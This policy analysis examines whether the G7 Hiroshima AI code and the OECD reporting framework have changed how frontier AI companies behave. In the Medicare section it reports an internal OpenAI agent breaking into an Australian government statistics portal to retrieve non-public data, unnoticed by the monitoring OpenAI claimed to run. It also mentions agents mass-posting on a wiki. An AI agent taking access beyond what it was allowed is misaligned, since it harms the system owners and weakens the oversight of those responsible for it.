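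Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 organisations that had submitted reports, mostly Japanese companies but also four American ones, and then held a consultation meeting. According to Bogen and colleagues, the organisations took part for various reasons and worried about the trade-off between flexibility and standardisation. They also objected when the researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

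The OECD met the same resistance from participants, who argued that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. This worry is reasonable if scorers reward favourable results, since a company that admits to a failed safety test would look worse than one that never mentions its tests. But scorers could instead reward specific, checkable answers, and the candid company would then score higher.

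The companies raising the objection also have an interest in the outcome. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may resist easier comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices, but they also point out that a company with better practices than its rivals gains little from reporting if readers can't see the difference. Some form of comparison might therefore encourage companies with strong practices to report and discourage the rest. Neither the OECD's analysis nor the Tokyo interviews can show whether it would, because both drew on organisations that had already chosen to report.

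### Whether version 2.0 answers the criticism

The OECD has acted on several of the complaints. In version 2.0 it replaced open-ended questions with structured ones tailored to model developers, application providers and deployers, according to Saeri and colleagues. It also added questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and about systemic risks, with indicative thresholds. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, called the new version good news for transparency. Readers should now find it easier to compare model developers, and a small firm that doesn't build models no longer has to answer questions about training them.

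However, choosing from fixed options takes companies less effort than describing their practices, and the answers may give outsiders less to investigate.

A larger gap is that the OECD still does not ask organisations which AI risks they are exposed to, or which risks each safeguard is meant to reduce. As Saeri and colleagues observe, a company could describe its risk management process without naming any risk it faces.

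A company can complete the OECD's questionnaire while saying very little. It could report that it red-teams its models, limits access to their weights and has a safety committee, without saying whether the testers looked for help with biological weapons, for deception or only for offensive language, or whether the committee had considered the most serious dangers. Companies that want to say more can do so, since some of the answer options mention specific risk areas and the OECD invites organisations in one question to describe situations in which their systems could pose intolerable risks.

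Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the world's 100 largest listed companies reported some measure to reduce AI risk, but rarely connected it to a particular risk. The researchers point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a model. It requires an organisation to list every control and justify including it or leaving it out. The OECD could ask companies for something similar, with each control matched to a risk.

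### Who checks the answers

Better questions would not solve the problem of verification, because OECD staff do not assess the substance of reports. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD may ask them for supporting information that it does not publish. It may also remove organisations from the page that displays the HAIP brand if their answers turn out to be untrue or inconsistent with their actions, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem first.

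Outsiders can check some answers, such as a company's claim that it publishes red-teaming results with each major release. Without access to the company, they cannot check what it writes about insider threats, the security of its model weights or how it handles incidents internally. For such claims, Bogen and colleagues want companies to state whether an independent auditor has reviewed any part of the report, who did so, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which answers had been audited.

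The pilot rules also allowed the OECD to remove an organisation from the brand page if it had not reported for over a year. By 30 November 2026, all nine organisations that had not reported again were past that limit, and SoftBank's only report was more than 19 months old. It is unclear whether the rule still applies, because at the launch of version 2.0 the OECD only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually. The nine old reports were still on the OECD's public list at the end of November, alongside the new ones.

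## Whether the G7 process has changed how frontier AI is developed

The G7 process could influence frontier AI by changing what companies do, what they disclose, or what later rules and agreements contain. Each claim needs different evidence:

- For practice, a company must have changed how it builds, tests or guards its models, and must have had no other sufficient reason to do so. An internal record of the decision would help. So would a comparison, before and after, of companies that report and similar ones that don't.
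- For disclosure, a company's Hiroshima report must contain something it had not already published.
- For later rules, a law or agreement must cite the code, copy its wording or use the OECD's questionnaire.

A company's compliance with the code doesn't show that the code changed its behaviour, because the G7 took parts of the text from promises that leading developers had already made. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, gave voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Their promises, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), included insider-threat programmes "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". In October 2023 the G7 used exactly those words in action 6 of the code. The code's passages on weapons development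 and on models that "self-replicate" also follow the White House text closely. When one of the seven companies tests for these dangers, it may be following the code, keeping its earlier promise or doing what it would have done anyway.

### The case for influence

Companies that have reported describe internal benefits. According to Bogen and colleagues, the process gives a company a structure for clarifying responsibilities, finding gaps, consolidating existing policies and agreeing on shared terms. It may help companies with immature processes improve them, and it gives those with sophisticated ones a reason to stop and coordinate. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, similarly describes "internal capacity-building and coordination", but it draws on the OECD's analysis of the same participants, so it adds little independent support.

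These benefits are plausible, because a company answering 39 questions has to find out which of its staff know the answers. But Bogen and colleagues describe the benefits in general terms and don't name a frontier developer that found and closed a gap. A small firm writing down its risk policy for the first time probably gains more than OpenAI does.

There is better evidence of an effect on disclosure. Wang and colleagues searched carefully for public signs that OpenAI had an insider-threat programme and found none up to the end of 2024. The OECD's questionnaire includes a direct question about this, and in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), OpenAI answered that it had a dedicated insider-threat team. The researchers may have missed an earlier statement, and the answer does not show when OpenAI set the team up. Still, OpenAI seems to have disclosed the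 team because the questionnaire asked about it.

Companies in different countries also answer the same questions under the framework, so a reader can compare a Japanese telecoms company with an American AI laboratory even when their answers lack detail. Perset and Fialho Esposito call the framework the first international voluntary tool for reporting on practices against the code. Most other documentation covers a particular model or data set, as Bogen and colleagues point out, whereas a Hiroshima report can describe how a whole organisation manages risk.

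Commentators made early predictions about how the G7's package would affect later rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, called it a promising signal of international alignment. Wang and colleagues thought the code might become the basis of a global agreement, although companies had not signed it, unlike some national commitments. The first substantial test of these predictions came with the Paris call of November 2026.

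### What else could explain the same conduct

The code appeared in the middle of a run of similar initiatives, many aimed at the same few companies.

| Date | Event | What it has in common with the code |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments; four of them found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Testing, security, sharing of risk information |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join the White House commitments; Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Testing for dangerous capabilities, with matching safeguards |
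| 30 October 2023 | The G7 issues the code | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Risk categories and thresholds |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | Risk management, accountability, transparency |
| August 2024 | OpenAI makes agreements with the US and UK AI safety institutes | Outside testing |
| February 2025 | The OECD opens the reporting framework | |
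| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risk management, security, incident reporting |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect, a year before New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reporting |

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework seven weeks after the code, so the dates alone don't rule out some G7 influence, but it had announced the team behind the framework four days before the code appeared. In its Hiroshima report, OpenAI bases its account of model risks on that framework and cites the August 2024 agreements as an example of its work with governments. The report mentions OECD guidelines only in a list of standards that OpenAI's risk management aligns with.

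The Seoul commitments are a particularly strong rival explanation. Their signatories include Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, none of which has reported under the Hiroshima framework. If any of the four published a safety policy after May 2024, the Seoul commitments are a more likely cause than the G7 code.

Companies also have other channels for sharing information about risks. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the members have used it. The agreement overlaps with action 4 of the code, and a company could satisfy both with the same message.

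Anthropic has dealt with the overlap between commitments by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. Wang and colleagues praise this as a model for other companies. The page helps readers check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but when one round of testing counts towards the White House, G7 and Seoul commitments, it does not show which of them, if any, led to the testing.

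Bogen and colleagues found it difficult even to explain how reporting is supposed to lead to safer AI. They warn that participants and observers may come to treat the reports as one more compliance or public relations exercise. To address this, they propose that companies state how their governance has changed over time and whether the reporting framework or something else prompted the change. These statements would also provide some of the missing evidence about the framework's effects.

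### The nearest measured comparison

Nobody has scored companies against the G7 code as Wang and colleagues scored them against the White House commitments. Their study covers the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their wording, and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

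The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest, at 13.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because Palantir, a data analytics company, gets zero in the first and full marks in the second. In either case, most of the companies had published nothing the researchers could count.

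A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Companies may also have earned points without the commitment changing what they did. All 16 reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market incentives, and several earned full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either.

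The results nonetheless partly apply to the G7 code, because the two texts share subjects and wording, and seven of the 16 companies have since reported under the Hiroshima framework. The table compares the scores of those seven with those of Meta, the highest scorer that has not reported.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Hiroshima reports by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Both versions |
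| Anthropic | 80% | Both versions |
| Google | 77% | Both versions |
| Microsoft | 73% | Both versions |
| Amazon | 67% | First version only |
| Salesforce | 50% | Both versions |
| Cohere | 43% | Version 2.0 only |
| Meta | 67% | None |

The seven companies that later reported averaged 68%, compared with a little over 40% for the nine that have never reported. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before the OECD opened the framework, so reporting cannot have caused this gap. The companies that took part were mostly those that already disclosed more, as the AI Safety Index grades also suggest. The OECD (2025) also found that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, which is another reason to expect participants to have started ahead. A 2027 comparison of openness between Hiroshima participants and other companies would have to account for that initial lead.

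The comparison has limits. Companies signed the White House commitments individually and publicly, so they may have felt more bound by them than by the G7's code. But the White House created no way to monitor what companies did, a flaw that Wang and colleagues single out and that the G7 later tried to correct. The study is therefore better evidence about the code before February 2025 than about the code with a reporting framework. It does not support the idea that companies reliably carry out vague promises.

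### The Medicare breach as a test

An incident in Australia provides more direct evidence about one of the code's actions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a request to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that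 the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI told the agency about the breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. The government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

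The following comparison with the code is the author's own. Under action 2, developers should deal with incidents "after deployment", so OpenAI could argue that an internal agent falls outside it. Action 4 fits better because it covers the whole life of a system. In it, the G7 asks developers to share safety information with public authorities "as appropriate". OpenAI eventually told the relevant authority and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The G7 set no deadline by which to judge the delay, though a critic could say that a responsible company would have told the authority within days.

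OpenAI's 2025 report, its only one under the framework at the time of the breach, would not have helped Australia much either. The company said it shared incident information "when appropriate", through direct contact with customers, partners or researchers, legal disclosures where required, and public posts about incidents with broader impact. It gave no timescale and did not say what it would do if its own agent broke into someone else's computer. For vulnerabilities it promised "coordinated disclosure", the usual practice in which a researcher privately warns the owner of a flawed system. The email to Services Australia resembled such a warning, but it fit the practice poorly because the discoverer of the flaw had already used it to get in.

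OpenAI also wrote in the report that it evaluated advanced agents in real time, using monitoring systems that "track and enforce safe behavior". Yet it documented the Medicare breach only after a retrospective review, almost two months later. The claim may have applied only to agents that customers use, or OpenAI's monitoring may have missed this one. Readers of the report could not tell which agents the claim covered, and the OECD did not check.

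OpenAI published a procedure for such cases only after the breach. In November 2025, seven months after OpenAI's first Hiroshima report, the Future of Life Institute looked for a serious-incident reporting framework at the company and recorded "No information found". In September 2026, after news coverage of other misbehaving agents, OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment*. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This order of events suggests that public exposure was a likelier trigger than the code.

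Stricter rules had gaps too. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that those categories did not clearly cover an episode in which OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. California's incident rules were already in force in June, but reports under them go to a state office. Australia needed someone to pass a warning across a border, and an international process is better placed to arrange that than any single legislature.

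OpenAI's late notification shows that a company can take part in the Hiroshima process, answer its questions on incidents and still take almost three months to warn a government. One case cannot show that the code has no effect anywhere, however, and OpenAI might have told nobody without years of pressure from governments, including the G7.

In November, Australia announced plans to legislate for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform. One suggested offence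 would apply to companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

### Why governments are looking for something more

G7 members have also considered new bodies for AI. In September 2026, Canada raised the idea of an AI safety organisation with its G7 partners. BNN Bloomberg reported that it would be a "technology stability board" that evaluates AI models before their release. Neither the code nor the questionnaire gives any outside body a model to test. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had suggested a global body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies. In October, the G7 digital ministers considered creating a high-level group of their own but did not decide to do so.

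The Paris call for AI safety and security came out on 9 November. According to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral, as did representatives of four civil society and research organisations. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list, which remained open to new signatories.

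The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. These commitments go well beyond the code, in which the G7 encouraged companies to assess themselves, but the call is also only a declaration.

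Supporters of the Hiroshima process can reasonably claim some credit. The call's signatories name the process first among the efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation" and promise to build on existing frameworks. Much of the call covers the same subjects as the code's first four actions. The G7 also meant the code as a stopgap, so a stronger successor would count as a success.

The same document also supports a less favourable reading. Three years after the G7 asked developers to work towards reporting incidents, the signatories wrote of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" on incident reporting. Only two of the seven G7 governments were among the first to sign. Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process, was not one of them, and neither was the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. In June, Li (2026) wrote in *G7 AI talks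 reveal trust gap behind US model power* that leading AI companies were asking for global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shaped them. If the United States will not accept firmer commitments within the G7, France and Canada have a reason to seek them with other partners, even if the Hiroshima process works well.

The acknowledgement in the call is fairly weak evidence of influence, because diplomats routinely credit earlier initiatives and the call also lists four others, including the Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting. The evidence would be stronger if the new evaluation framework reused the OECD's questions or drew on the reports companies have already filed. So far, there is better evidence that the process gave later negotiators shared subjects and vocabulary than that it changed how frontier developers train, test or release models.
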